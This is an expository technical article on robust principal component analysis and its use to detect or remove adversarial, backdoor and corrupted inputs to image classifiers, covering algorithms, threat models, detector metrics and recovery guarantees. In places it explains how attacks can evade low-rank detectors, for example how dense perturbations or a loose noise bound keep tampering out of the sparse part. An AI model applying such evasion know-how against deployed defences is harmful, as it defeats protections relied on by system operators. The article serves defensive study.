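# Detecting adversarial and corrupted inputs with low-rank and sparse decompositions

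## Regular patterns, sparse errors and three kinds of attacker

Low-rank and sparse decomposition writes a table of numbers as the sum of two tables. The low-rank part holds whatever repeats across the data, such as the unchanging background of a film. The sparse part is zero almost everywhere and holds the exceptions. Statisticians and engineers developed the method, under the name robust principal component analysis (robust PCA), for data in which some entries are badly wrong. Researchers in machine learning security have since used it to find or remove an attacker's changes to an image, a prompt or part of a training set. This use assumes that unaltered data are regular and that tampering is rare and irregular. The assumption is reasonable for some attacks but, at least in its simplest form, is a poor one for the most studied attack on image classifiers.

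### What one wrong number does to ordinary PCA

Suppose three thermometers in one room take five readings each, and all three record deviations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 from the average temperature. In a matrix with one row per thermometer and one column per moment, every column is a multiple of the pattern (1, 1, 1), so the matrix has rank one. The rank is the smallest number of patterns that can be scaled and added to produce every column. A thousand images can likewise form a matrix with a thousand columns, each listing the pixels of one image.

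Any matrix $M$ also splits into layers of rank one,

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{T} + \dots$$

where each $u_i$ is a pattern of unit length, each $v_i$ gives the share of that pattern in every column, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strong the layers are. The rank equals the number of singular values above zero. For the thermometers the singular values are 5.48, 0 and 0. Real measurements carry small disturbances that make all of them positive, so in practice "low rank" means a few large singular values and a tail close to zero.

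Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the $k$ strongest layers and drops the rest, which gives a matrix of rank $k$ that is as close as possible to the data in total squared error. With $k = 1$, the leading component of the thermometer data gives each instrument the same weight, 0.58.

Now suppose a clerk misplaces a decimal point, and the last reading of the third thermometer becomes 20 instead of 2. The singular values become 20.4, 3.1 and 0, so the rank rises to two. The leading component now weights the thermometers 0.11, 0.11 and 0.99, so one bad entry out of fifteen has made it describe mostly the third thermometer instead of the room. (Textbook PCA first subtracts each row's mean, but this only changes the weights to 0.14, 0.14 and 0.98.) A larger error would tilt the component further. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (Candès, Li and colleagues, 2009) states that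 a single grossly corrupted entry can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. This happens because PCA minimises squared error, as *Robust PCA Study of TEM Images of Gold Nanospheres* (2026), a recent application to electron microscopy, notes. A miss of 18 adds 324 times as much to the total error as a miss of 1, so the best fit shifts towards the outlier.

The residuals are a bigger problem for error detection than the tilt. The new rank-one fit is only 0.45 away from the column with the wrong reading, but 2.47 away from the error-free first column. A detector that flagged columns by their distance from the fit would therefore flag clean data and miss the error.

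### The background and the pedestrians

The remedy is to give the gross error a place of its own:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1&0&1&2\\-2&-1&0&1&2\\-2&-1&0&1&20\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1&0&1&2\\-2&-1&0&1&2\\-2&-1&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}
+
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&18\end{pmatrix}
$$

This is the model $M = L + S$, where $L$ has low rank and $S$ is sparse. The nonzero entries of $S$ can be arbitrarily large, but there must be few of them. In the example, no other change to a single entry brings the rank back to one, so the split identifies the corrupted entry and the size of its error. Classical PCA instead assumes $M = L + N$, where the noise $N$ can affect every entry but must be small.

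The best-known early demonstration of the model used surveillance video. Candès and colleagues took 200 greyscale frames from an airport camera, each 176 by 144 pixels, and stacked them as the columns of a matrix with 25,344 rows and 200 columns. The hall looks nearly the same in every frame, so the background has low rank. People walking through it cover a small share of the pixels and differ from frame to frame. Principal component pursuit, the group's convex program, put the hall in $L$ and the moving pedestrians in $S$ without any labels marking which pixels belonged to people. It took about 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time.

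One person in the film stood still throughout, so the method placed that person in $L$ with the furniture. It sorts by regularity, regardless of whether the content is harmless, so an alteration that appeared in the same form in every column would also end up in $L$. The paper notes that its proof covers errors scattered at random over the matrix, whereas a pedestrian is a connected blob, so the theory does not guarantee the good result it reports.

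The model appealed to people who study attacks because it allows errors of any size in unknown places, which is roughly what a defender has to expect, and because it needs a description of normal data but no examples of the attack. Candès and colleagues listed "malicious tampering" among the causes of gross errors, along with occlusions and sensor failures, and mentioned tampered ratings in recommendation systems as a possible use. They also observed that in some applications the sparse part is the thing one is looking for. A tampering alarm is one such application.

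### What attackers change, and by how much

Attacks on a machine learning system can come before or after training. An adversarial example, which comes after training, is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an altered input $x'$ that is less than a small distance $\epsilon$ from the original $x$ but that the model labels differently. Its example is a well-known photograph of a panda that a classifier confidently labels a gibbon after a change that people can hardly see. A jailbreak is a related attack on language models, in which a prompt gets a model past the restrictions on its output.

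Poisoning attacks happen earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training samples or, where many participants train a model jointly, submits altered updates, and so changes what the model learns. A backdoor attack is a special case of poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a square of white pixels used as a backdoor trigger. The attacker adds the square to poisoned training images, and the trained model then gives the attacker's chosen label to any image that contains it. The attacker must reach both the training data and the later test inputs, so a defender has two chances to detect the attack.

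Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the three usual measures of the size of such a change: the number of altered pixels or entries ($L_0$), the Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$), and the largest alteration to any single entry ($L_\infty$). The choice of measure matters a great deal for a method that looks for sparse errors. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the standard CIFAR-10 test set, has 3,072 entries, three per pixel, here on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

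| Change to the image | Entries altered | Largest alteration | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Every entry moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 |

The two changes have almost the same length, but $S$ would contain three large numbers and 3,069 zeros for the first and no zeros for the second.

Most research on image classifiers concerns changes like the second. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, fix the attacker's budget on CIFAR-10 at a largest alteration of 8/255, and at 4/255 on the bigger pictures of ImageNet; a separate ranking limits the Euclidean length to 0.5. A cap on the largest alteration says nothing about how many entries may change, and a sensible attacker will use them all. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the classifier's error measure, its loss, rises with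 entry $i$. A small change $r$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i r_i$. If the only rule is that no $r_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the best choice is to move every entry by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of $g_i$, which yields $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each entry left alone is a gain forgone. This is the fast gradient sign method,

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and the only entries it leaves in place are those with a zero gradient and those already at the end of the brightness scale.

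The typical adversarial perturbation of an image is small and dense. It resembles the noise $N$ much more than the sparse part $S$, so a defence designed to find a few large errors is poorly suited to it. Other attacks do fit the sparse model. Wiyatno and colleagues describe one that needs to change only a single pixel, and Vassilev and colleagues recount how black and white stickers fooled a road-sign classifier. The white-square trigger is also sparse. Even a dense change to one image can count as sparse within a larger set. If the defender stacks a thousand images as columns of a matrix and the attacker has altered one of them, the damage fills that column and leaves the other 999 untouched. Such column-sparse corruption calls for its own version of robust PCA.

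### Faults, oblivious attackers and adaptive attackers

The same alteration can be a nuisance or a serious threat, depending on what produced it. A dead sensor or a smudged lens is a random fault that isn't aimed at the model's weak points, so an average over many trials describes the risk well. Croce and colleagues accordingly score common corruptions by average accuracy, in a ranking separate from the adversarial ones. Averages are misleading when an attacker chooses the input, because he can search for failures that random trials would rarely find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

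An oblivious attacker searches for inputs that fool the model without accounting for any defence. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the corruption to fool both the model and the defence. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of adversary. Their "zero-knowledge" adversary is oblivious, and the other two are adaptive. The "perfect-knowledge" adversary has the detector's parameters. The "limited-knowledge" adversary knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but lacks the parameters and the exact training data. Against a low-rank defence, the limited-knowledge attacker could collect similar images and estimate the normal pattern from them.

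This distinction is easily confused with the one between white-box and black-box attacks, which concerns how much the attacker knows about the system. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states that the zero-knowledge adversary has the classifier's parameters and is unaware only of the detector. A paper can therefore report success against a "white-box attack" after testing only an oblivious attacker.

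Carlini and colleagues call a test against oblivious attackers a bare minimum, and say that passing it in no way suggests the defence will survive further attacks. They follow a principle that cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century, that one may keep a key secret but should assume the opponent knows the method. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, and reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all of those produced by AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks. But AutoAttack optimises against the classifier and has no term for evading a detector. The result is therefore good evidence about oblivious attackers, but it doesn't show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who also tries to evade them.

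### Raising an alarm or cleaning the input

After splitting an input into $L$ and $S$, a defender can use the result for detection or purification. Detection measures the sparse part and raises an alarm if it is large, after which the system typically declines to classify the input. Purification discards the sparse part and passes $L$ to the classifier, and it may not report the change. Since a purifier always returns an answer, the natural test is the classifier's accuracy on purified inputs, both altered and unaltered. Testing on unaltered images matters because they also have fine detail that does not fit the low-rank pattern, and purification removes this detail along with any tampering. High accuracy after purification does not show that the size of the sparse part would reliably reveal tampering, since many unaltered images may also have a large sparse part.

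Researchers turned to detecting adversarial examples after attempts to classify them correctly had failed. Vassilev and colleagues report that later work found detection to be as hard as building a defence that classifies correctly, even though a detector does not have to work out the right label.

A detector produces a score, here some measure of the size of $S$, and the defender picks a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of altered inputs that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, where their designers had not claimed they would work, and found that catching 70% of adversarial examples meant flagging 40% of clean images. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 incoming images are adversarial.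 At those rates, the detector would flag 7 of them and 3,996 clean images. Even a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms, so a detector often needs a very low false positive rate to be usable in practice.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This is a convenient summary, but it can hide poor performance at low false positive rates, which matter most to defenders. For example, a detector might give its highest scores to a tenth of the clean inputs, rank all the altered inputs next, and put the remaining clean inputs last. Its area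 would be 0.9, yet it would catch no altered inputs at any false positive rate below 10%.

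## How robust PCA computes the split

In the thermometer table the right split was visible at a glance. A computer needs a rule for choosing among the infinitely many pairs of tables that add up to $M$. The obvious rule is to prefer the simplest pair, with few patterns in $L$ and few nonzero entries in $S$:

$$\min_{L,S}\ \operatorname{rank}(L)+\kappa\,\|S\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=M$$

Here $\|S\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries, and $\kappa$ sets how much one of them counts against one pattern. As an example, take a 4 by 4 table of ones and raise its top left entry to 11:

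$$
\begin{pmatrix}11&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
+
\begin{pmatrix}10&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

This split has one pattern and one nonzero entry, so it scores $1+\kappa$. Leaving everything in $L$ scores 2 because the altered table has rank two, and moving everything into $S$ scores $16\kappa$. The true split has the lowest of the three scores for every $\kappa$ between 1/15 and 1.

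Both counts are hard to minimize because they change in jumps. Changing an entry of $S$ from 0 to 0.001 raises the count as much as changing it from 0 to 1,000, and from an arbitrary starting split, most small changes don't affect the score. An algorithm therefore has no slope to follow and would have to try possible locations for the errors. Sixteen entries allow 65,536 sets of locations. For the airport film, which has 5,068,800 entries, the number of sets has about 1.5 million digits. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, call the version of this problem that counts whole columns combinatorial and intractable. *Decomposition into Low-rank plus Additive Matrices for Background/Foreground Separation* (2015), a review of methods for video, classes the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows reasonably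 with the size of the table.

### Sums in place of counts

Principal component pursuit replaces each count by a sum:

$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=M$$

The nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, whereas the rank only counts those above zero. Likewise, $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of $\|S\|_1$ adds to the total being minimized. Candès and colleagues set it to $1/\sqrt{\max(n_1,n_2)}$ for a table with $n_1$ rows and $n_2$ columns, which gives 0.5 for the 4 by 4 example and 0.0063 for the airport film.

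The new objective is convex, meaning that its value at the average of two splits is never more than the average of their values. Any split that no small change can improve therefore has the lowest possible value, so an algorithm can keep making small improvements without getting stuck at a worse split. Like the counts, the sums favour exact zeros. Reducing an entry from 0.001 to 0 lowers the sum by as much per unit as reducing it from 1,000 to 999. With a squared penalty, the reduction per unit almost vanishes near zero, so small nonzero values would remain all over $S$.

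In the example the table of ones has a single singular value, 4, so the true split costs 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Leaving everything in $L$ costs 14, since the altered table has singular values 11.36 and 2.64. Moving everything into $S$ costs 0.5 × 26 = 13. There are infinitely many other splits, but a single auxiliary table rules them all out:

$$
Y=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/6&1/6&1/6\\1/6&5/18&5/18&5/18\\1/6&5/18&5/18&5/18\\1/6&5/18&5/18&5/18\end{pmatrix}
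$$

Multiplying $Y$ and $M$ entry by entry and adding the products gives 5.5 + 1 + 2.5 = 9. The largest singular value of $Y$ is 1, so the same sum for $Y$ and any $L$ is at most $\|L\|_*$. No entry of $Y$ exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, so the sum for $Y$ and any $S$ is at most $0.5\,\|S\|_1$. Therefore $\|L\|_* + 0.5\,\|S\|_1$ is at least 9 for every split of $M$, and the true split, which attains 9, is optimal. *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices* (Lin, Chen and Ma, 2010) states the dual problem for the pursuit, which is to find the $Y$ that gives the largest sum with $M$ under these two limits.

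The same $Y$ works whether the corner entry rises by 0.1, 10 or a million, so the size of the error doesn't matter here. For the thermometer table with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{5}$, the optimal split also isolates the error, with 18 in $S$ at the misread entry and zeros elsewhere.

### The alternating algorithm

Candès and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both solve the program with an augmented Lagrange multiplier method. It drops the strict requirement that $L+S=M$ and charges for violations instead:

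$$\|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1+\langle Y,\,M-L-S\rangle+\frac{\beta}{2}\|M-L-S\|_F^2$$

The bracket $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and sums the results, as above, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\beta$ is a positive penalty. The multiplier $Y$ is a table that accumulates the mismatch. Finding the best $L$ and $S$ together is hard, but each has a simple formula when the other is fixed. The algorithm starts with $S=0$ (and $Y=0$ in the version of Candès and colleagues), then repeats four steps.

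1. Compute the singular values of $M-S+Y/\beta$, subtract $1/\beta$ from each, replace negative results by zero, and put the layers back together. The result is the new $L$.
2. Move every entry of $M-L+Y/\beta$ towards zero by $\lambda/\beta$, and set entries smaller than that to zero. The result is the new $S$.
3. Add $\beta(M-L-S)$ to $Y$.
4. Stop if $\|M-L-S\|_F$ is below $10^{-7}$ times $\|M\|_F$. Otherwise return to step 1.

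The algorithm printed in the 2009 preprint by Candès and colleagues does not minimise the expression above, because it uses thresholds of $\beta$ and $\lambda\beta$ and subtracts the multiplier in step 1. Implementers can find the correct version in Lin and colleagues.

Candès and colleagues set the penalty to the number of entries divided by four times the sum of their absolute values. In the example this is 16/104, so step 1 subtracts 6.5 from each singular value, stopping at zero, and step 2 has a threshold of 3.25. In the first round, step 1 reduces the singular values 11.36 and 2.64 to 4.86 and 0. This leaves one pattern, tilted heavily towards the altered corner as in ordinary PCA, which accounts for 4.66 of the 11 in that corner. The remaining 6.34 exceeds the threshold by 3.09, and step 2 moves this excess into $S$. The other leftovers, 0.44 and 0.93, are below the threshold, so $S$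 is zero everywhere else.

| Round | Corner entry of $L$ | Corner entry of $S$ | Bottom right entry of $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.66 | 3.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4.89 | 6.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 9.01 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 10.44 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 10.50 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 10.04 | 1.01 |
| Limit | 1 | 10 | 1 |

As $S$ takes over the error, the table that remains for step 1 looks more like a table of ones, the pattern straightens, and more of the error moves to $S$. The algorithm finds the right location for the error and the right rank for $L$ in one round, and the remaining rounds adjust the sizes. Step 1 subtracts 6.5 from every singular value, which would leave $L$ too small if the multiplier $Y$ did not compensate. In the limit, $Y$ raises the leading singular value to 10.5 before the subtraction, which leaves 4. $Y$ converges to the table used to prove the split optimal.

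Many splits add up to $M$, so a small mismatch alone doesn't prove that the split is optimal. Lin and colleagues therefore also require that $S$ has almost stopped changing. Each time it has, they multiply $\beta$ by 1.6 to speed up the method. They prove that the method converges if $\beta$ never falls and the sum of $1/\beta$ over all rounds is infinite. If $\beta$ grows too quickly, the steps become so small that the algorithm can stop at a wrong split.

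### How the weight moves content

The example shows directly what $\lambda$ does.

| $\lambda$ | Cost with everything in $S$ | Cost of the true split | Cost with everything in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 31.2 | 16 | 14 |

The true split is optimal for any $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 1. Below that range, the whole table moves into $S$, including the regular pattern. Above it, the error moves into $L$, so $S$ shows no sign of tampering.

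Two extreme cases make the standard weight, $\lambda=1/\sqrt{n}$, plausible. An $n$ by $n$ table of ones is pure pattern, and its penalty is $n$ in $L$ and $\lambda n^2$ in $S$. A table with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has a penalty of 1 in $L$ and $\lambda$ in $S$. With the standard weight, each table's penalty is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large in the wrong part as in the right one. The recovery proof by Candès and colleagues allows a range of weights, from which they chose this simple one. They stress that the user has nothing to tune.

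In a second film, of a lobby where the lighting changes abruptly, the same group found that doubling $\lambda$ gave slightly more appealing pictures. Real images are not exactly low-rank, so content shifts gradually between the low-rank part and $S$ as $\lambda$ changes. Lowering $\lambda$ sends more of the fine detail of clean images into $S$, which can cause false positives. Raising it leaves more of an alteration in the low-rank part, where a detector may miss it. A threshold on the size of $S$ is therefore only meaningful for the $\lambda$ at which the defender set it.

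### Small noise everywhere

The equation $L+S=M$ leaves no room for the slight disturbances in any real measurement, so the pursuit must push them into one part or the other. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, add a third term, $M=L+S+N$, and assume only that the noise is small in total, $\|N\|_F\le\delta$. They keep the objective and the weight and relax the constraint:

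$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|M-L-S\|_F\le\delta$$

Under the conditions that make the original pursuit exact, their error bound is proportional to $\delta$. But the user has to choose $\delta$, and the program treats anything that fits within it as harmless. Suppose a thousand colour images of 32 by 32 pixels carry noise of 1/255 per entry. The noise over the whole stack has a Euclidean length of 6.9. An attacker who moves every entry of one image by 8/255 adds a change of length 1.74, which raises the total only to about 7.1. If $\delta$ is set slightly too high, it covers the attack along with the noise, and the attack might not show up in $S$ at all.

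### Whole columns

Outlier Pursuit, the method of Xu and colleagues, addresses corruption that fills entire columns. It writes $M=L+C$ and charges for the Euclidean length of each column of $C$:

$$\min_{L,C}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\sum_j\|C_j\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+C=M$$

*Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), a review, notes that McCoy and Tropp proposed the same program at almost the same time under the name low-leverage decomposition. The algorithm's only new step is the one that shrinks the sparse part. This step sets any column shorter than the threshold to zero and shortens the rest by the threshold without changing their direction. A column therefore enters or leaves $C$ as a whole, however its entries are distributed.

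Xu and colleagues also use a different weight, $3/(7\sqrt{k})$, where $k$ is an upper bound on the number of corrupted columns. A defender who suspects at most 10 corrupted images in a thousand would use 0.136, and one who suspects up to 100 would use 0.043. The smaller weight lowers the penalty for marking a column as corrupt. The method does not need the rank of $L$.

The two penalties differ greatly for the standard attack on image classifiers. The next table applies them to a stack of 1,000 images of 3,072 entries each, in which an attacker has altered one image. The entrywise weight is $1/\sqrt{3072}=0.018$, and the column weight is 0.136.

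| Change to one image | Cost in $S$, charged by entry | Cost in $C$, charged by column | Most it can add to $\|L\|_*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turns white | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1.73 |
| Every entry moves by 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.24 | 1.74 |

In principal component pursuit, moving the white pixel from $L$ to $S$ lowers the objective substantially. Moving the dense change does not lower it, because that change adds at least as much to the penalty on $S$ as it could to the penalty on $L$. The two amounts are equal when the change has the same size in every entry and the table has at least as many rows as columns. Outlier Pursuit gives both changes nearly the same penalty, and moving either one from $L$ to $C$ lowers its objective. This comparison assumes that the clean images have exactly low rank. In a real collection, each clean image also has some detail that the low-rank part doesn't capture,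 so moving an unusual but unaltered image into $C$ can lower the objective for the same reason as moving an altered one.

When Outlier Pursuit succeeds, it identifies the corrupted columns and the space that the clean ones span, but it does not recover the clean version of a corrupted column. $L$ generally keeps whatever part of the corrupted column lies in that space. Xu and colleagues argue that no method could do better, since a column with every entry corrupted contains nothing to recover. This doesn't matter for detection, which only requires identifying the corrupted columns, but a purifier could not rely on the result.

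### What each round costs

General-purpose solvers for convex programs need few rounds, but the work per round grows with the sixth power of the table's side length, so doubling the side multiplies the work by 64. Candès and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both put the practical limit of these solvers at about 100 rows. Each round of the alternating algorithm takes much less computation. Steps 2 and 3 process each entry a few times. Most of the work is in step 1, where a full singular value decomposition takes on the order of $n_1 n_2\min(n_1,n_2)$ operations, about a billion for the airport film.

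Since step 1 discards all layers below the threshold, a program can save time by computing only the strongest $r$, which takes closer to $n_1 n_2 r$ operations, but it has to guess $r$ in advance. Lin and colleagues observed that the rank of $L$ usually rises to the true rank and stays there, so they compute one more layer than the previous round needed and increase the number if that is too few. They also found that the partial computation is often slower than the full one once it covers more than a fifth of the layers, so the saving depends on the data having low rank.

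The timings come from random square tables whose rank is 5% of their side length, with errors in 5% of the entries. The accelerated proximal gradient method is an older solver. The exact multiplier method repeats steps 1 and 2 until their results converge before each update of $Y$. The inexact method, described above, performs each step once per round.

| Method | 1,000 by 1,000: decompositions | Seconds | 3,000 by 3,000: decompositions | Seconds |
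|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated proximal gradient | 126 | 58 | 126 | 1,106 |
| Exact multiplier method | 29 | 33 | 30 | 765 |
| Inexact multiplier method | 22 | 10 | 22 | 212 |

The number of decompositions hardly depends on the size of the table, so larger tables take longer almost entirely because each decomposition takes longer. Real data need more rounds. Candès and colleagues needed 806 for the airport film, at about three seconds each, and 642 for 58 photographs of one face. They report that the inexact method of Lin and colleagues finds a visually similar split of the film in fewer than 50 rounds, but they preferred the slower solver because the convergence guarantee for the faster one was weak at the time.

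The choice of solver also affects $S$. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues on a table with 900,000 corrupted entries, the inexact multiplier method returned 899,990 nonzero entries. The older proximal gradient method returned 980,933 because it left many tiny values where there should be zeros. A detector that counts nonzero entries would get a count about 9% too high, but one that adds up their sizes would barely be affected.

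Principal component pursuit is still often criticized for the amount of computation it requires. In *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026) describe this as the method's weakness and the problem newer methods try to address. Their paper is about sparse PCA, a different technique with a similar name, which looks for patterns that each involve only a few variables. They state that their method, Adversarial PCA, does not aim at robustness to outliers.

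### Faster methods and the assumed rank

Non-convex methods try to satisfy the original counts directly. Alternating projections, an approach from 2014, fits $L$, the best table of a given rank, to $M-S$, then puts every entry of $M-L$ above a cut-off into $S$ at its full size, and repeats. In the 4 by 4 example, with an assumed rank of one and a cut-off of 5, the whole 11 in the corner first goes into $S$. The corner of $L$ is then 0.65 after one fit, 0.86 after two and 0.94 after three, approaching 1. The method doesn't shrink the values, so it needs no multiplier to restore them, and each fit needs only as many layers as the assumed rank. Later versions work with a sample of the rows and columns, or learn their settings from training data.

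With a non-convex method, the user loses the guarantee that going downhill leads to the best split. Some of these methods have convergence proofs, but the result can depend on the starting point, the cut-off and above all the rank. If $L$ is allowed rank two in the example, the answer is no longer determined, because a table of ones with any number in the corner has rank at most two. The procedure then stops immediately with 0 in the corner of $L$ and 11 in $S$. If it instead starts by fitting $L$ to the whole table, it stops with all 11 in $L$ and an empty $S$, and a detector would flag nothing.

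Setting the rank too low causes the opposite error. If some of the thermometers stood in a second room with its own temperature curve, a rank-one $L$ could not describe both rooms, and correct readings would end up in $S$. The assumed rank controls the split between $L$ and $S$, as $\lambda$ does in the convex program, but it changes only in whole steps. Each increase lets $L$ absorb another pattern, whether that pattern comes from genuine variety or an attack.

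All these methods process a complete table, so each new input requires solving the problem again with one more column. Online methods, also called robust subspace tracking, keep a current set of patterns and split each column as it arrives. Suppose the pattern (1, 1, 1) is already known and the thermometers report 2, 2 and 20. The method finds the multiple of the pattern that gives the smallest sum of absolute errors. This is the median, 2, and the sparse part is (0, 0, 18). A least-squares fit would have chosen the mean, 8, and left errors of −6, −6 and 12, spreading the error across all three thermometers. This small fit replaces the decomposition of the whole table, and the method then adjusts its patterns slightly to follow gradual changes in the data. However, each column is split without using later ones, so a mistake in the current patterns affects the columns that follow until the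 updates correct it.

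## When the split is provably right, and which corruptions fall outside the proof

In the 4 by 4 example, the auxiliary table $Y$ showed that the true split had the lowest objective value. A defender doesn't know the true split, so he needs a condition on the clean data and the corruption that guarantees the split with the lowest objective value is the true one. Several groups have proved such conditions, which differ mainly in whether they assume the positions of the wrong entries are random or chosen by an attacker.

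### Tables with more than one good split

No method can split every table correctly. A table with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one and also has a single nonzero entry, so it could belong to $L$ or to $S$. Candès and colleagues use this example to argue that the low-rank part must not itself be sparse. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009) point out in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* that the corruption can also cause the ambiguity. If it exactly cancels the first column of $L$, the damaged table has zeros in that column and its rank is no higher than that of $L$. Leaving $S$ empty then gives a simpler split than the true one.

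In both cases, the same content could go in either $L$ or $S$. Let $\Omega$ be the set of tables that are zero wherever $S$ is zero. Let $T$ be the set of changes that $L$ can absorb, to a first approximation, without an additional pattern. For the 4 by 4 table of ones, $T$ consists of the tables whose entries are $a_i+b_j$, an amount for the row plus an amount for the column. A 10 in every entry of the first row has this form, but a lone 10 in the corner doesn't. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that, even when $\Omega$ and $T$ are known, the split can be determined only if the zero table is the only one in both.

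They test for overlap with two numbers. The first, $\xi(L)$, is the largest entry a table in $T$ can have when its largest singular value is 1. The second, here written $d(S)$, is the largest singular value a table in $\Omega$ can have when no entry exceeds 1. If a nonzero table belonged to both sets, the product $\xi(L)\,d(S)$ would be at least 1, so a smaller product rules out overlap. For the table of ones, $\xi(L)$ is 0.87. With the corner altered, $d(S)$ is 1 and the product is 0.87. With the whole first row altered, $d(S)$ is 2 and the product is 1.73.

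### Incoherence

Candès and colleagues exclude sparse low-rank parts with a condition called incoherence. Let the matrix $U$ have the $r$ patterns $u_i$ of $L$ as its columns, and let $V$ have their shares $v_i$. Incoherence with parameter $\mu$ requires

$$\max_i\|U^Te_i\|^2\le\frac{\mu r}{n_1},\qquad \max_j\|V^Te_j\|^2\le\frac{\mu r}{n_2},\qquad \max_{i,j}|(UV^T)_{ij}|\le\sqrt{\frac{\mu r}{n_1n_2}}$$

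where $U^Te_i$ is row $i$ of $U$. The squared lengths of the rows of $U$ add up to $r$, so their average is $r/n_1$, and $\mu$ limits how far the most heavily used row may exceed this average. The smallest possible value, 1, means that the patterns involve all rows and columns equally. The table of ones reaches it. The thermometer table has $\mu=2$, because its outermost readings carry twice the average weight. A 4 by 4 table with a single nonzero entry has $\mu=16$, because the largest entry of its $UV^T$ is 1 and the third inequality allows this only if $\mu$ is at least 16. The singular values don't matter.

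In a stack of images, a small $\mu$ means that each pattern covers many pixels and recurs in many images. The clean data must meet this condition, and data that nobody has tampered with can fail it. If a stack of 1,000 photographs has rank 10 and one photograph shows something that none of the others contain, then $\mu$ is at least 100. A defender can't check the condition directly, because he sees only $M$.

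In the third inequality, each entry of $UV^T$ limits how much the nuclear norm can fall per unit moved out of that position. If every entry of $UV^T$ for the observed table is smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value, moving anything to $S$ raises the sparsity penalty by more than it lowers the nuclear norm, so the optimal $S$ is zero.

### Errors in random positions

The theorem of Candès and colleagues concerns an $n$ by $n$ table whose low-rank part is incoherent and whose $m$ corrupted entries lie in positions drawn at random, with every set of $m$ positions equally likely. Principal component pursuit with $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$ then returns exactly $L$ and $S$, with probability at least $1-cn^{-10}$ for some constant $c$, provided that

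$$\operatorname{rank}(L)\le\frac{\rho_r\,n}{\mu(\log n)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\le\rho_s n^2$$

In the rank limit for a rectangular table, the smaller side replaces $n$ outside the logarithm and the larger side replaces it inside. As the table grows, the rank can therefore grow almost in proportion to the smaller side, and the corrupted share of the table can stay constant.

The theorem gives no values for the positive constants $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$. For a stack of 1,000 colour images with 3,072 entries each, the rank limit is $15.5\,\rho_r/\mu$. Even if $\rho_r$ were 1, the limit would be at most 15 patterns in perfectly spread data. The result explains why the method can work on large tables, but a defender can't use it to check whether his own table qualifies.

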